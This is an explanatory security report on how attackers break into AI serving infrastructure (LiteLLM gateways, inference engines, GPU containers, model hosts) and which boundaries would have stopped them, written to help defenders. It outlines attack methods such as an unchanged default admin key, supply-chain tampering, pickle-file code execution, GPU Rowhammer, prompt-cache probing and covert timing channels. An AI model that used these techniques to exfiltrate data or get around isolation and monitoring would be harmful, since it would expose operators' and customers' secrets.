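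The 2005 account is milder. The researchers had permission to analyse perimeter firewalls on only two of the three networks, and after the review the analysts either fixed each network or decided that it was already secure. If the 2006 paper relies on the same trials, "often" describes a very small sample. The trials are fairly good evidence for the narrower claim that an organisation can have a handful of serious gaps between its compartments without knowing it. In a later trial on a network of more than 250 hosts, the laboratory's tool again helped to find a previously unknown configuration error.

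Firewall rules that block only incoming connections also don't stop attacks on programs such as web browsers, because the user's own machine opens the connection to the malicious site. When the laboratory extended the tool to cover these attacks, it found that they posed a serious threat to a working network of 85 hosts.

### How boundaries fail

Compartments often share an administrator. The chat service's control plane has to reach every component, so default-deny rules and service identities both let it through. If the engineers use one account to run the control plane for all ten cells, anyone who steals that account controls all ten. A separate account for each cell would limit the theft to one cell, but only if the engineers don't keep all the passwords in the same place. At Equifax, the attackers found the separate passwords for 48 databases in one store.

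Signing keys can cause the same problem less visibly. Suppose the gateway signs customers' tokens with a secret key and the database uses the same key to check them. Anyone who breaks into the database can then forge a token for any customer. With public-key signatures, the gateway signs with a private key, and the other services hold only a public key, which can check signatures but not create them. The private key is still a single point of failure if every cell accepts its signatures. An intruder who copied it from one gateway could forge tokens for all 100,000 customers without waiting for them to log in. Short token lifetimes wouldn't help, because the intruder could keep signing new tokens.

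Exceptions accumulate because a rule that lets too much through goes unnoticed, whereas one that blocks legitimate traffic breaks something and draws complaints within minutes. Equifax's traffic inspection could stay broken for about a year, from the certificate's expiry until its replacement, because the traffic kept flowing. In the chat service, an engineer fixing a failed deployment might add a temporary rule that lets the application server call the control plane, then forget to remove it. The service would then allow 12 of the 42 possible connections instead of 11, but the extra one leads to the component that controls all the others.

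The company can give each exception an expiry date, so that the connection closes if everyone forgets about it. It can also test the boundaries from the inside, for example with a small program on the application server that tries every forbidden connection once a day and raises an alarm if any succeeds.

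## How do intruders get into AI backends?

In the attacks documented so far, intruders got into AI backends by ordinary routes: servers left open to the internet, flaws in gateways and other supporting software, leaked keys, and tampered packages. In the 2026 incidents described below, they mainly took credentials and computing power. None of the published accounts mentions stolen model weights, but much of the software involved did not store any.

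LiteLLM is the software that comes up most often. It is an open-source gateway that lets applications use models from many providers. It holds a key for each provider, so an intruder who takes over the gateway can use all of those accounts. If the company running the chat service sends requests to an outside model whenever its own GPUs are busy, its gateway holds that provider's key as well as its customers' credentials.

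### What internet scans count

A scanner tries the standard network ports at many addresses and identifies the software from its replies, such as a version number or a list of models. In 2025 Hou and colleagues counted 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services running on 15 kinds of serving software. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) summarises the study as finding a widespread lack of authentication and encryption. The unauthenticated services were concentrated on well-known ports, where scanners can easily find them.

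A more recent scan by Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (addresses where software accepts requests). *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that only 2% of them had an HTTP authentication gate. Some of the others may check for a key inside the application, so the share that anybody could use is probably below 98%. Counts depend heavily on which software the researchers look for, so the lower total in this scan doesn't show that exposure has fallen.

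These scans count exposed servers, whether or not any harm was done. Cisco's Talos team found just over 1,100 exposed servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models on one's own machine. Only about 20% of them had a model that strangers could use, according to the networking company Tailscale. The rest could still accept unwanted changes, such as uploads of untrusted models. Some servers in any scan may also be decoys that researchers set up to look exposed.

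Scans can miss weak authentication too. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that 294 of 3,074 exposed gateways tested by the cloud security company Wiz accepted "sk-1234", an example administrator key that their operators had never changed. A scan that only checked whether a server asks for a key would have counted all 294 as protected. In Wiz's tests, the example key exposed the providers' keys and gave a way to reach the operator's cloud permissions. A second, different layer of defence, such as accepting administrator requests only from an internal network, would have made the key useless to an outsider.

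### What decoys record

A honeypot is a decoy server that has no legitimate users, so nearly everything that reaches it is a scan or an attack. Hammouchi and Lenzini's honeypot, InferD, imitates 14 AI services, including vLLM, Ollama and LiteLLM. It answers every request with a prewritten reply and never runs anything an attacker sends. It ran on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026, and the first probes arrived within hours.

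InferD recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Most of this was reconnaissance. Seventy-one percent of the addresses sent a single request, and 64% of the requests were just for the front page or a list of models. A substantial share of the addresses belonged to known scanning services.

The serious attacks came from three addresses, which sent 601 requests to the imitation LiteLLM gateway. The attackers tried to abuse a feature for testing a connection to an outside tool, which starts whatever program the request names. Their program would have searched the machine for about 80 named secrets, such as provider keys, then used the machine's cloud identity to look in password vaults. Somebody was evidently still developing the program, because a second version appeared three days after the first and could also search Microsoft's cloud and Kubernetes, a system for managing containers.

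The program was designed to put the stolen credentials in the gateway's reply to the attacker's request. Egress filtering would have missed the credentials because the gateway would not have opened a new connection to send them. Blocking outsiders from the test feature would have prevented the theft.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that attackers used the same feature against its decoys, which ran LiteLLM, Ollama and several frameworks for building agents. They installed a cryptocurrency miner, made the connection test appear to succeed, and deleted the files while the miner kept running in memory. Others exploited a flaw that made LiteLLM's tool gateway accept any token, even a single character. Some attackers read LiteLLM's master key directly from the running program, because no file on the disk contained it. Taking keys out of files is worthwhile, but it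 doesn't protect them from an intruder who can run commands inside the gateway.

Other decoys have also recorded attacks. Pillar Security's honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day, according to Techzine. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts, including the exploitation of a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure. Some of the attackers Zenity observed used hijacked AI endpoints to run hacking agents against other organisations. If attackers used the chat service this way, the company would pay for the computing and might have to explain the attacks to the victims. These totals shouldn't be added or ranked, because sessions, requests and attempts are different units and the decoys differ in number and type.

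Honeypots are good evidence that attackers soon find an open server, but weak evidence about who attacks a well-defended one, because they mostly attract opportunists who try every address they can find. An attacker who wants one company's weights has little reason to visit an anonymous server. A careful attacker can also recognise InferD by asking it a question with a checkable answer, since its replies involve no reasoning. InferD recorded no multi-step sessions by AI agents. Nobody used its planted credentials either, but the researchers had not yet put those credentials where thieves would find them.

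### Break-ins at working services

Microsoft (2026) investigated three break-ins at real AI deployments and published its findings in August. The table gives its assessment of each.

| Software | Likely way in | What the intruders took |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, a gateway | Two flaws, one that ran commands and one that weakened the authentication in front of it | Provider keys, the master key, database records, computing power |
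| RAGFlow, which lets models search a company's documents | An unidentified flaw in the exposed application | Provider keys as administrators entered them |
| Kestra, which runs automated workflows | A flaw that bypassed the login | Secrets from neighbouring containers, computing power |

In the LiteLLM case, the intruders could run commands with the gateway's rights. They read its environment variables (the settings a program receives when it starts) and found the provider keys and its database's address and password. They logged in to the database and copied the model settings and the keys the gateway had issued to its users. They also installed a miner, removed rival miners, and added their own login key so they could return.

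Authentication was meant to protect the command feature, but the second flaw could remove that layer. Restricting the feature to an internal network would have added a layer that didn't depend on LiteLLM's code, so the intruders would have needed another way in. A boundary around the database would have helped less, because it would have to let the gateway through to check its users' keys.

Egress filtering probably would have limited this theft, unlike the one attempted on InferD. The intruders had three programs for sending data out, in case one was missing or blocked, but all three sent it to the intruders' own servers. A rule that allowed connections only to approved model providers would have stopped all three and blocked the download of the miner. Data can still leave in DNS lookups, so Microsoft recommends filtering those too.

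Microsoft also recommends giving each team its own gateway key with a spending limit, which restricts how much a thief can spend with a stolen team key. The limit doesn't apply once an intruder has copied the provider's key, because the intruder can then call the provider directly. The chat company would need a second limit on its account with the provider.

The RAGFlow intruders changed the application so that it copied each provider key when an administrator entered it. If the company noticed strange charges and replaced the key, as is usual, it could give the intruders the new key by entering it in the same application. Read-only application files would have been a useful extra layer of defence, because the change could not have survived a restart. Before the intruders ran any code, they got RAGFlow's server to fetch a web address they had supplied, probably to test for request forgery.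 That request might have given the company several days' warning.

Kestra's container had access to the Docker socket, the connection through which software controls the containers on a host. The intruders used it to read the other containers' settings, including any passwords and keys stored there, without breaking out of their own container. Removing this connection would have protected those secrets but would not have stopped the mining, which needed only the container the intruders already controlled.

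An intruder can get into an AI backend without exploiting a flaw in AI software. In July, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on an attack on a LiteLLM gateway with access to Amazon's model service, which began with attempts to guess an SSH password. One expert compared it to cloud break-ins going back to at least 2018, and said the gateway mattered because of its blast radius. The operator needed to close SSH to the internet or refuse password logins, because patching LiteLLM would not have blocked this route.

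A fifth case involves MLflow, which teams use to track experiments and manage models. Arghire (2026), in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, reports that attackers exploited a critical flaw in it to steal credentials and secrets. The flaw allowed server-side request forgery, the same type of attack used against Capital One. Blocking MLflow from internal addresses it doesn't need to contact would have been a useful layer of defence, and narrow cloud permissions would have limited the value of any stolen credentials. MLflow isn't among the chat service's seven components because it isn't used to answer customers, but if the company's engineers use it, a map of only those seven components omits a route intruders could take.

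### Through the supplier

Intruders tampered with LiteLLM's releases twice in 2026, so operators could let the attackers in by installing an update. The second attack is better documented, and *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's account of it.

On 27 May a LiteLLM developer accidentally published a file containing the master key to an experimental internal tool. The tool ran AI agents that proposed changes to the company's code. The company soon removed the file, but it never revoked the key. On 10 October an intruder used the key to get into the tool and found an access token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The agents only needed to propose changes, but the token carried all the rights of the owner of the company's GitHub organisation.

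With that token, the intruder altered automated build jobs to expose their secrets, including two engineers' tokens. The intruder then tried to make the release system take its code from a malicious source. Strict approval rules blocked the first attempt, so the intruder used the owner's token to switch them off.

Publishing a release normally required an authorised engineer and a special account locked to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could publish. The intruder started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

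This release process had several layers of defence, but the owner's token was a common cause of failure across them. As Wang acknowledges, the intruder could also have used it to remove the physical-device rule. A third approver would have added little, because the intruder could have removed that requirement with the same token. Revoking the leaked key in May would have closed the route altogether. A token limited to proposing changes would have stopped the intruder from changing the approval rules, although the intruder might still have extracted secrets from some build jobs.

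The malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, on 21 October. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) reports that it stayed there for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and that infected container images stayed up for about two and a half hours. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the malware stole credentials through Python's startup hooks. The malware therefore ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM.

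Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The number of victims is probably much lower, since one company's build system can download the same package many times. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could use. By late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

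In the earlier attack, in March, two malicious LiteLLM versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes, an even shorter window. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that 95% of the affected organisations were exposed before those versions appeared, during a collection run that lasted five days, so most of the exposure must have come through another route. Trivy, a security scanner, is a likely candidate, because Lee's *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) reports that the same group tampered with it.

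Estimates of the damage in March are also uncertain. Markovic reports that the security firm Hudson Rock linked a stolen 153-gigabyte archive to 2,488 corporate domains. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, says more cautiously that the releases may have exposed those organisations' credentials. A company's name in the archive doesn't prove that anyone used its credentials.

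A customer can avoid many short-lived attacks by choosing when to update. If the chat company had rebuilt its gateway ten times a day at random times, always installing the newest LiteLLM, it would have had about a 53% chance of installing October's malicious version from PyPI. With one rebuild a day, the chance would have been about 7%. If it had pinned the version and waited a day before accepting any new release, the chance would have been zero.

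The delay also holds up security fixes. One day is probably acceptable for most fixes, given that Zenity's attackers took up to five days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, but the company needs a way to make exceptions. Waiting also works only if somebody else notices the problem first. Delaying only the gateway's updates would have done little for most of March's victims if they were exposed through another tool, so the company has to apply the same rule to its scanners and build tools.

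Compartments determine how much a malicious package can steal once it is installed. On the chat service's gateway, it could take customers' credentials and the provider's key, though egress filtering might stop it from sending them out. On a build machine in the control plane, it might find credentials for every other component. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed the October version to replace every password and key the affected computer could reach, and a company with narrow compartments would have had far fewer to replace.

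### Software that trusts its network

Many of these exposures have the same cause. Hammouchi and Lenzini argue that AI serving software is often designed for a trusted network, which its developers leave the operator to provide. Ollama, for example, accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but its documented set-up for several users opens it to every network the machine is on. Ray, which spreads AI work across many machines, has a control dashboard that requires no authentication by design, because its developers expect a firewall around the whole cluster. Attackers exploited clusters without such a firewall in the ShadowRay campaign.

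An ordinary bug becomes much more serious when a backend accepts connections from anywhere. A flaw in Ollama known as Probllama let an attacker reach files outside the folder meant for models. Because the multi-user set-up accepted outside connections, attackers could exploit the flaw remotely and gain full control of the machine. A default-deny rule that let only the application server connect would have blocked them, but not an intruder who already controlled the application server.

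The same assumption can be built into the connections between an engine's own processes. Large models often run as several processes that exchange data over a network. In 2025 the security firm Oligo reported that several inference engines received this data with a method that can run code hidden in a message, and did not check who had sent it. Anyone who could connect to the internal port could therefore take over the engine. Oligo called the pattern ShadowMQ and found it in software from Meta and Nvidia, and in the open-source engines vLLM and SGLang. Developers had copied code between projects, and one SGLang file carried a note that it was adapted from vLLM.

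ShadowMQ undermines one obvious way of adding diversity. Suppose the chat company runs vLLM on half of its GPU hosts and SGLang on the other half to keep one flaw from affecting them all. The copied code gives both engines the same colour, in Mell and colleagues' terms, so an intruder who can exploit the flaw in one can exploit it in the other. Closing the engines' internal ports to everything except the processes that need them would protect both. It would also help against a similar undiscovered flaw, as long as the intruder starts outside those processes.

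Operators make mistakes, but they are not solely to blame, because the mistakes are predictable. Wiz lists Ollama, Flowise, Langflow and several other AI tools that ship without authentication. If a product is safe only behind a firewall, some of its users will run it without one. Developers could protect all of those users by requiring a password at installation, whereas a warning in the manual can help only those who read it. Better defaults would not have prevented the October attack on LiteLLM, though, because the intruder had a valid key.

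## How well can model-serving machines be isolated from each other?

Giving each tenant (a customer or team that shares infrastructure with others) a separate virtual machine with a whole GPU isolates them fairly well, but containers on a shared GPU host have failed repeatedly. Researchers who broke out of GPU containers could control the whole host. The weaknesses they have found in hardware partitions and separate GPUs are mostly timing leaks, which can reveal the length of a prompt but not its text. Tenants who only send text to a model need much less separation than tenants who run their own code beside it.

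### Five boundaries

The table lists the common boundaries from weakest to strongest.

| Boundary | What an intruder must break | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The host's kernel, or careless file permissions | Almost none |
| Container | The host's kernel, or the software that starts containers | Very little |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | gVisor's own kernel, then the host's kernel through a limited set of requests | Slower memory operations; some programs don't run |
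| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The hypervisor, then a filter around it | Slower start and more memory per tenant |
| Dedicated host | Another machine, through the network or the control plane | Idle hardware |

Processes and containers send their requests, known as system calls, directly to the host's kernel. gVisor puts a second kernel, Sentry, between the container and the host. Sentry runs as an ordinary program and handles most system calls itself. According to *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), Sentry can make at most 84 kinds of call to the host, whereas Linux has more than 300. An intruder has to take over Sentry and then find a flaw that one of those 84 calls can reach. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) still rates gVisor below a full virtual machine, because gVisor relies on the host's operating system.

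Firecracker is a stripped-down virtual machine that Amazon built to run customers' short programs. *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) explains that it emulates only the few devices these programs need, which saves memory and start-up time. Emulating fewer devices also leaves an intruder less code to attack.

Counting the protections on each product would give the wrong ranking. *AI Code Sandboxes* counts four for gVisor and two for a product based on Firecracker, but gVisor's four form the boundary itself, while the other product has a hypervisor in addition to its two.

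*Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one program beside up to seven memory-heavy neighbours to measure how much neighbours slow each other down. In ordinary containers and in gVisor, the program slowed as more neighbours started. gVisor was also slower from the beginning, because it maps memory twice. Under Firecracker, the program was slow just after starting, but the neighbours made no difference after that.

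*Nanvix* (2026) finds that even small virtual machines start much more slowly than lighter sandboxes, and that fewer of them fit on a host. This matters for the chat service's tool runner, which might start a fresh sandbox for every program. It matters much less for an inference engine that runs for weeks, because loading a large model usually takes far longer than starting its virtual machine.

### What a GPU adds

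A GPU gives intruders another way around these boundaries. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's driver runs with the host kernel's privileges, allocates GPU memory and keeps programs out of each other's data. Every container that uses the GPU has to send commands to this driver, so a flaw in it can give an intruder control of the host.

gVisor doesn't close this route. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), a design proposal, describes passing GPU commands on to the host's driver. It lists extra isolation between GPU programs as a non-goal. Firecracker originally left out GPUs altogether, though a later entry in Firecracker's changelog adds basic support for giving a virtual machine direct use of a hardware device.

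Linux can give a tenant's virtual machine direct use of a GPU through a feature called VFIO. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* explains that the tenant's software then drives the GPU without the host's driver, and that nothing else can be using that GPU. An intruder who exploits the tenant's driver gains control of only that tenant's virtual machine. The GPU can still read and write the host's memory directly, so a hardware unit called the IOMMU has to limit which parts it can reach. According to Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough*, its GPU plugin won't start in this mode if the IOMMU is off.

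Large models further complicate isolation because they need several GPUs with fast links between them. A virtual machine that serves such a model has to control the links as well as the GPUs. NVIDIA's tools for isolated containers can assign both the GPUs and the switches that connect them. Kubernetes has a setting that restricts each assignment to a predefined group of linked GPUs, but it is at an early stage and off by default.

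If a model runs across two hosts, a strong boundary between them achieves little, because each host holds part of the weights and receives intermediate results from the other. The engine's processes must also accept each other's messages, and ShadowMQ showed that some engines ran code hidden in those messages. It is safer to treat both hosts as one compartment and put the boundary around it.

### Ways to divide a GPU

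Time-slicing lets programs take turns on one GPU, while NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several run at once. The driver gives each program a page table, which lists the memory it may use. But *SLA-Aware Distributed LLM Inference Across Device-RAN-Cloud* (2026) notes that neither method isolates memory or faults in hardware, so an error in one program may disrupt the others. *DeepShare* (2026) reports that programs under MPS also compete for computing units and memory bandwidth.

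NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU into partitions, each with its own computing units and share of the cache. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) tested how predictable inference times were when programs shared a GPU, and found that MIG isolated them well. A newer NVIDIA method, Green Contexts, reserves computing units with little overhead but doesn't isolate memory.

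MIG divides the GPU but not the host. If the tenants run in containers, they still share a kernel and a GPU driver, and a flaw in either can let an intruder escape a partition. Giving each tenant a whole GPU and a virtual machine removes the shared driver, but the GPU then sits idle whenever its tenant has no work for it.

### Escapes from GPU containers

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit needs high privileges on the host because it connects containers to the host's GPUs. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a 2025 flaw that let attackers use those privileges. When a GPU container started, the toolkit ran a set-up program outside the container, and this program accepted settings from the container's image. One standard Linux setting makes a program load an extra library. With a three-line image definition, an attacker could supply both that setting and a malicious library, which the host would run with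 full privileges.

On a shared host, the attacker could then read or alter every other customer's data and models. The attacker only needed to get an image run on the host, which did not have to be reachable from the internet. The chat company builds its own images, so its main risk was a malicious image from a supplier.

Wiz had found another flaw in the toolkit in 2024 that also allowed a full host takeover. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists a third, published in January 2025, that let a crafted image change a program on the host. *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists another from July 2026, with a severity of 8.5 out of 10. An attacker could change something after the toolkit had checked it but before the toolkit used it. Red Hat lists 1.19.1 as a fixed version.

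The toolkit has had four serious flaws in about two years, so another is likely. Wiz recommends assuming there will be one and putting at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation, around each tenant. If a tenant's containers and GPU are inside one virtual machine, the toolkit runs there too, so an attacker who exploits it is still inside that machine.

### When a model is a program

An attacker may be able to run code on an AI hosting company's machines without exploiting a flaw. PyTorch, the most popular software for building models, has traditionally saved them in a Python format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these instructions can call any function, so loading a model saved this way runs whatever code its author put in the file.

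In 2024, Wiz tested how well Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, isolated the machines that serve them. According to Attacking Cloud Service Providers' *AI/ML Services Attack Surface*, a chapter of an online security course, the researchers copied GPT-2, added code that opened a connection back to them, and uploaded the result as a private model. Hugging Face's scanner flagged the file as dangerous, but the platform loaded it anyway. The researchers gained full control inside a container and took the host machine's credentials from its metadata service. They could then use those credentials to move through the cluster.

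At SAP AI Core, the researchers submitted an ordinary training job. A filter in the same compartment as the job was supposed to restrict its network access, but the filter's rules exempted one user ID, so the researchers ran the job under that ID. They then found an administration service on the internal network that required no login, and it gave them control of the cluster and every customer's cloud credentials. If the filter had run outside the job's compartment, the job could not have used the exemption. Requiring a login for the administration service would have added a second layer of defence.

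Replicate, another hosting company, had locked down its containers better, and the researchers didn't escape from theirs. But their container shared a network connection with a neighbouring container that was already logged in to a queue, which carried every customer's prompts and results unencrypted. By inserting commands into that connection, the researchers could read and change other customers' results. Running the container in a virtual machine would not have prevented this if the queue's connection had still been inside the virtual machine. Replicate needed to restrict what each connection could do in the queue.

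Some of these routes are now easier to close. The newer version of AWS's metadata service can keep containers from obtaining the host's credentials. The safetensors format stores a model's weights without executable code, so a hosting company that accepts only safetensors files and no custom code avoids the pickle problem. A flaw in the engine that reads the files could still let an attacker in. Many hosting companies also accept customers' containers, which run code regardless of the format of the weights.

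Excessive permissions also remain a problem. The security team Unit 42 found that a custom training job on Google's Vertex AI ran under an identity that could read and write every storage bucket in the project. After a later finding about AI agents on the same platform, Google recommended that customers replace the default identity with one of their own that has fewer permissions. In 2025 Wiz wrote that it had again used container escapes to reach customer data, this time at Replicate and DigitalOcean.

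### Data left in memory

Tenants who take turns on the same hardware may be able to read data that earlier tenants left in memory. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed this on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, which did not clear a small, fast area called local memory between programs. On one AMD card, the attack recovered about 181 megabytes during a single answer from a seven-billion-parameter model.

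An attacker could use this data to reconstruct the answer by working out which openly available model was running, copying the input to its last layer, and combining that input with the layer's public weights. The input was small enough to fit in local memory. The attack would be harder against a secret model, since the attacker wouldn't have the last layer's weights. NVIDIA and Arm said their GPUs were unaffected. By February 2024, Apple and Qualcomm had fixed some devices, while AMD was still looking into a fix.

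Prompts can also remain in ordinary memory. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) found that prompt text could still be recovered from a serving process while that process handled later requests from other tenants. The software copies the prompt several times as it reads the request, adds the chat format and passes the text along, and it doesn't erase the copies when it finishes. Clearing the memory allocator's reserves wouldn't remove every copy, because the application creates copies elsewhere too.

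A customer who can only send prompts can't normally read these leftovers, but an intruder who takes over the engine can, which exposes some conversations from before the break-in. Restarting the engine regularly would limit how far back the leftovers go, but each restart requires loading the weights again.

### Flipped bits

Memory can also change without anyone writing to it. DRAM, the main type of computer memory, stores each bit as an electrical charge in a grid of rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same rows so often that charge leaks from the rows next to them and flips bits there. The program can then alter memory it has no permission to write to.

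*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to use Rowhammer to flip bits in a GPU's memory. It flipped eight bits across four memory banks on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, but none on an A100 or a laptop's RTX 3080. A year later, Lin, Yan and colleagues used such flips on an A6000 to alter the attacker's own page table, which gave the attacker access to all of the GPU's memory. The attacker could then read another program's cryptographic keys, copy a language model's weights, and reduce the accuracy of other models from as much as 80% to zero by changing a single branch in the GPU's code.

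Lin and colleagues also gained full control of the host machine, even with the IOMMU on, by corrupting data that the GPU driver trusted. Two similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, worked only with the IOMMU off, which Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes as the default setting. The IOMMU is still a useful layer, but it doesn't protect a driver that trusts whatever the GPU writes to the memory they share.

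NVIDIA's main recommendation was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs any single flipped bit in a small block of memory and detects two. ECC slows these GPUs by up to 10% and uses about 6% of their memory, and two cloud providers were renting out the GPUs with ECC off. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then showed that ECC isn't enough. Its attack produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with GPUHammer's 16, by opening the rows next to the target more often than the decoy rows. With that many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same block, which is more than ECC can repair.

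On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error stops every program on the GPU, and at a typical recovery time of 18 minutes the machine would be unavailable for about 23% of the day. The attack also took over the host in a test with no other tenants. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the final step to control the GPU's memory took under two minutes. The long search gives an administrator time to notice a rise in corrected errors, but the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so the administrator has to check it early.

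GPUThor caused no bit flips on the GPUs it tested that use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type of memory in the data-centre GPUs that usually run large models. Companies that use those GPUs have less to worry about for now. But better attack methods alone raised the number of flips on one model of GPU from 16 to 114,000, so a GPU that has resisted current methods may not resist future ones.

### Shared prompt caches

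An attacker can exploit a prompt cache without running code. When a model reads a prompt, the engine computes intermediate values for each token (a word or piece of a word). Engines such as vLLM and SGLang keep these values and reuse them when another prompt starts with exactly the same text. The second prompt gets a faster answer, so its sender can tell that somebody recently sent the same opening. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) found that cached responses took 0.22 times as long as uncached ones on vLLM with an A100 GPU.

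If the attacker knows how a secret prompt begins, they can try possible next words until one gets a fast response, then move on to the word after it. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) recovered eight consecutive positions of a test prompt this way on a commercial service. The eight positions held 16 bits of information. If these were spread evenly, each position had four possibilities, so guessing one position at a time would take at most 32 guesses, compared with up to 65,536 for guessing all eight together. The real attack needed extra requests because each wrong guess also enters the cache and can later look like a match.

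The chat service's customers have some protection because their records come before the question in the prompt. Two customers' prompts therefore differ as soon as the records begin, and an attacker can't put a victim's records in front of the attacker's question. If the question came first, an attacker could test whether somebody had recently asked it. Services that let users write the whole prompt are more exposed.

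Intermediaries can undo the separation that model providers offer. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found no sharing of cached prompts between accounts when requests went directly to OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. When the same requests went through the gateway OpenRouter, all three providers shared cached prompts between OpenRouter's customers. The sharing rate was 100% for Groq but 4.8% for OpenAI. OpenRouter sent everyone's requests with its own provider credentials, so each provider treated OpenRouter's customers as a single customer. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own keys.

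Sun and colleagues later found the same problem in all five open-source gateways they tested with a shared credential. On OpenRouter, one account could detect another's prompts through 12 of 28 model listings, which carried about a third of the traffic in their sample. The chat company has this problem whenever it sends requests to an outside model under a single key. Anthropic separates caches by workspace but limits each organisation to 100 workspaces. Even if the company used all 100, an average of 1,000 of its 100,000 customers would share each cache.

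The company can prevent cache matches between customers on its own engine by including a secret value for each customer, called a salt, in the cache lookup. *Mirage* (2026) argues that this also removes the savings from sharing, and *CachePrune* (2026) argues the same about restricting reuse to one user's session. Delaying the fast responses instead would slow them to about the speed of the slowest uncached ones.

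But most of the savings come from text that isn't secret. Sun and colleagues modelled a shared cache for public instructions, with a separate cache for each customer's text after that. This kept most of the reuse and raised costs by only 1.7% to 2.5%. The chat service would share the cache for the company's instructions and separate everything from the customer's records onwards.

### Timing leaks between GPU tenants

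Dividing a GPU's hardware removes many of these routes but leaves some parts shared. In *Behind Bars* (2026), by Gu, Levine and colleagues, a program in one MIG partition could detect when a program in another started work on the GPU, because certain memory instructions affected timing across the divided cache. If the second program is running a language model, the pattern of these starts is related to what the model is processing.

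*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes another link between tenants on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU. The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses each part of the processor's memory and moves the busiest parts closer to the GPU. All MIG partitions share the counters and the driver that handles the moves, so one tenant's activity changes the timing of another's. An attack using these timing changes could identify another tenant's language model about 90% of the time and estimate the number of tokens processed to within five on average.

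NVIDIA replied that it didn't consider this a security issue. It said the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, the connection between its chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answered that the attack doesn't need a shared link. NVIDIA is right that the leak doesn't reveal the prompt's text, and many tenants could accept it. But a tenant that needs to hide which model it runs or how heavily the model is used can't rely on MIG alone.

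Tenants with a whole GPU each can still share a path through the host's memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) timed one GPU's memory reads while a language model on another GPU moved data to the host. The delays revealed the length of each answer almost perfectly. They also often revealed whether the model had refused a request, if its refusals were shorter than its answers. The full attack worked on about two thirds of fresh runs. It failed against a standard vLLM set-up that moved data in short bursts, and putting the two tenants on separate memory controllers almost eliminated the signal.

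These links also let two cooperating programs communicate secretly. An intruder inside a compartment with no network access could use one to send data to an accomplice who rents the neighbouring partition. The fastest low-error channel in *PAGE404* carried about 8,500 bits a second, enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in 0.03 seconds. Sending the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, would take about four years. Such leaks therefore threaten keys and other short secrets on a shared GPU much more than the weights.

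### Which tenants can share what

*Best practices for AI workload security on GKE*, Google Cloud's guidance for its Kubernetes service, advises companies that serve several tenants to separate them with measures such as dedicated groups of machines and network rules, limit each tenant's request rate, and encrypt each tenant's stored data with a different key. It also recommends running generated code and untrusted tools in sandboxes such as gVisor or small virtual machines, and partitioning caches to defend against timing attacks.

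The table combines this guidance with the demonstrated attacks.

| Tenants | What they can reasonably share | What to keep separate |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who only send text to the company's model | The engine, its GPUs and the cache of public instructions | Records, cached private text and request limits |
| Teams in one company that trust each other's code | A GPU, preferably with MIG if they need steady performance | Credentials and permissions |
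| Customers who bring their own models or code | A host, with a virtual machine and a whole GPU each | Kernels, drivers, queues and administrative networks |
| Customers who must also hide their activity from each other | The building and a filtered network | Hosts, and any linked groups of GPUs |

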